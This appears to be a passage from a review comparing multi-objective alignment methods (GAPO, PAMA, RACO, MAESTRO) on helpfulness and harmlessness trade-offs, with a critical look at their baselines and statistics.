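Researchers report better trade-offs with multi-objective methods than with weighted sums, but as with fairness methods, a gain over a poorly tuned baseline may be little evidence of the best achievable trade-off. Some of the clearest results are for GAPO, which Li and colleagues used to train Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences. They scored the trained model with the same reward models they had used in training.

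| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary fine-tuning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both, with MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Both, with GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training for helpfulness or safety alone badly damaged the other, while joint training improved both. On prompts from HH-RLHF, which Li and colleagues did not use for training, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness, compared with 9.44 for training on helpfulness alone. MGDA, which also trains on both objectives but without GAPO's rescaling, scored 10.90, so joint training itself accounts for much of the gain.

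A version of GAPO that accepts user weights beat an ordinary weighted sum when the weights were fairly balanced, at 40% to 60%, but did slightly worse at 20% and 80%. This version adds up the rescaled gradients with fixed weights, so its steps are no longer guaranteed to improve both objectives. Both versions of GAPO save memory by computing gradients only for the model's last layer, which the proofs don't cover.

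PAMA's advantage shrank on the largest model in its tests. With GPT-2, it beat a weighted sum on positive sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23), the two qualities He and Maghsudi rewarded. With LLaMA-2 7B, it was more harmless (0.44 against −0.13), but its responses were shorter (3.14 against 5.35). Neither model was better on both measures, so the result could be a different point on the same trade-off. The weighted sum used fixed weights, and other weights might have matched PAMA. The experiments on the larger models used a single random seed.

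*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that starts from the user's weighted gradient and adjusts it to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. RACO limits the adjustment so that it doesn't override the user's weights. In about 60% of the paper's summarisation examples, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality conflicted with brevity. RACO still produced a better trade-off curve than a weighted sum or AMoPO, a competing method.

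RACO's safety results were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines, and RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% across comparisons. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, in which a win rate between about 39% and 61% could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tuned the size of RACO's adjustment for different groups of models. A plain weighted sum has no such setting, so RACO may have had more chances to find a good result. They prove that RACO converges to points that are also stationary for the weighted sum, which gives no reason to think RACO can reach models that a weighted sum can't. It may do better because it finds better stationary points or makes faster progress.

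Lee and colleagues report more tuning of their baselines than was reported for the main GAPO, PAMA and RACO comparisons. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and concentrates training on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. They searched over learning rates for two competing methods that they had to rebuild. They also compared MAESTRO with the strongest baseline, Bone Soups, at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better trade-off curve each time. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's curve covered an area of 10.6 in the space of scores, compared with 9.5 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when they rescored the responses with reward models that no method had used in training.

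MAESTRO also matched or beat 11 models that were each trained for a single weighting. Those models took 102 GPU-hours in total, compared with 9 for MAESTRO. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on it as a model trained for all of them. Where MAESTRO did better, the separately trained models must have fallen short of the best result for their own weighted sum.
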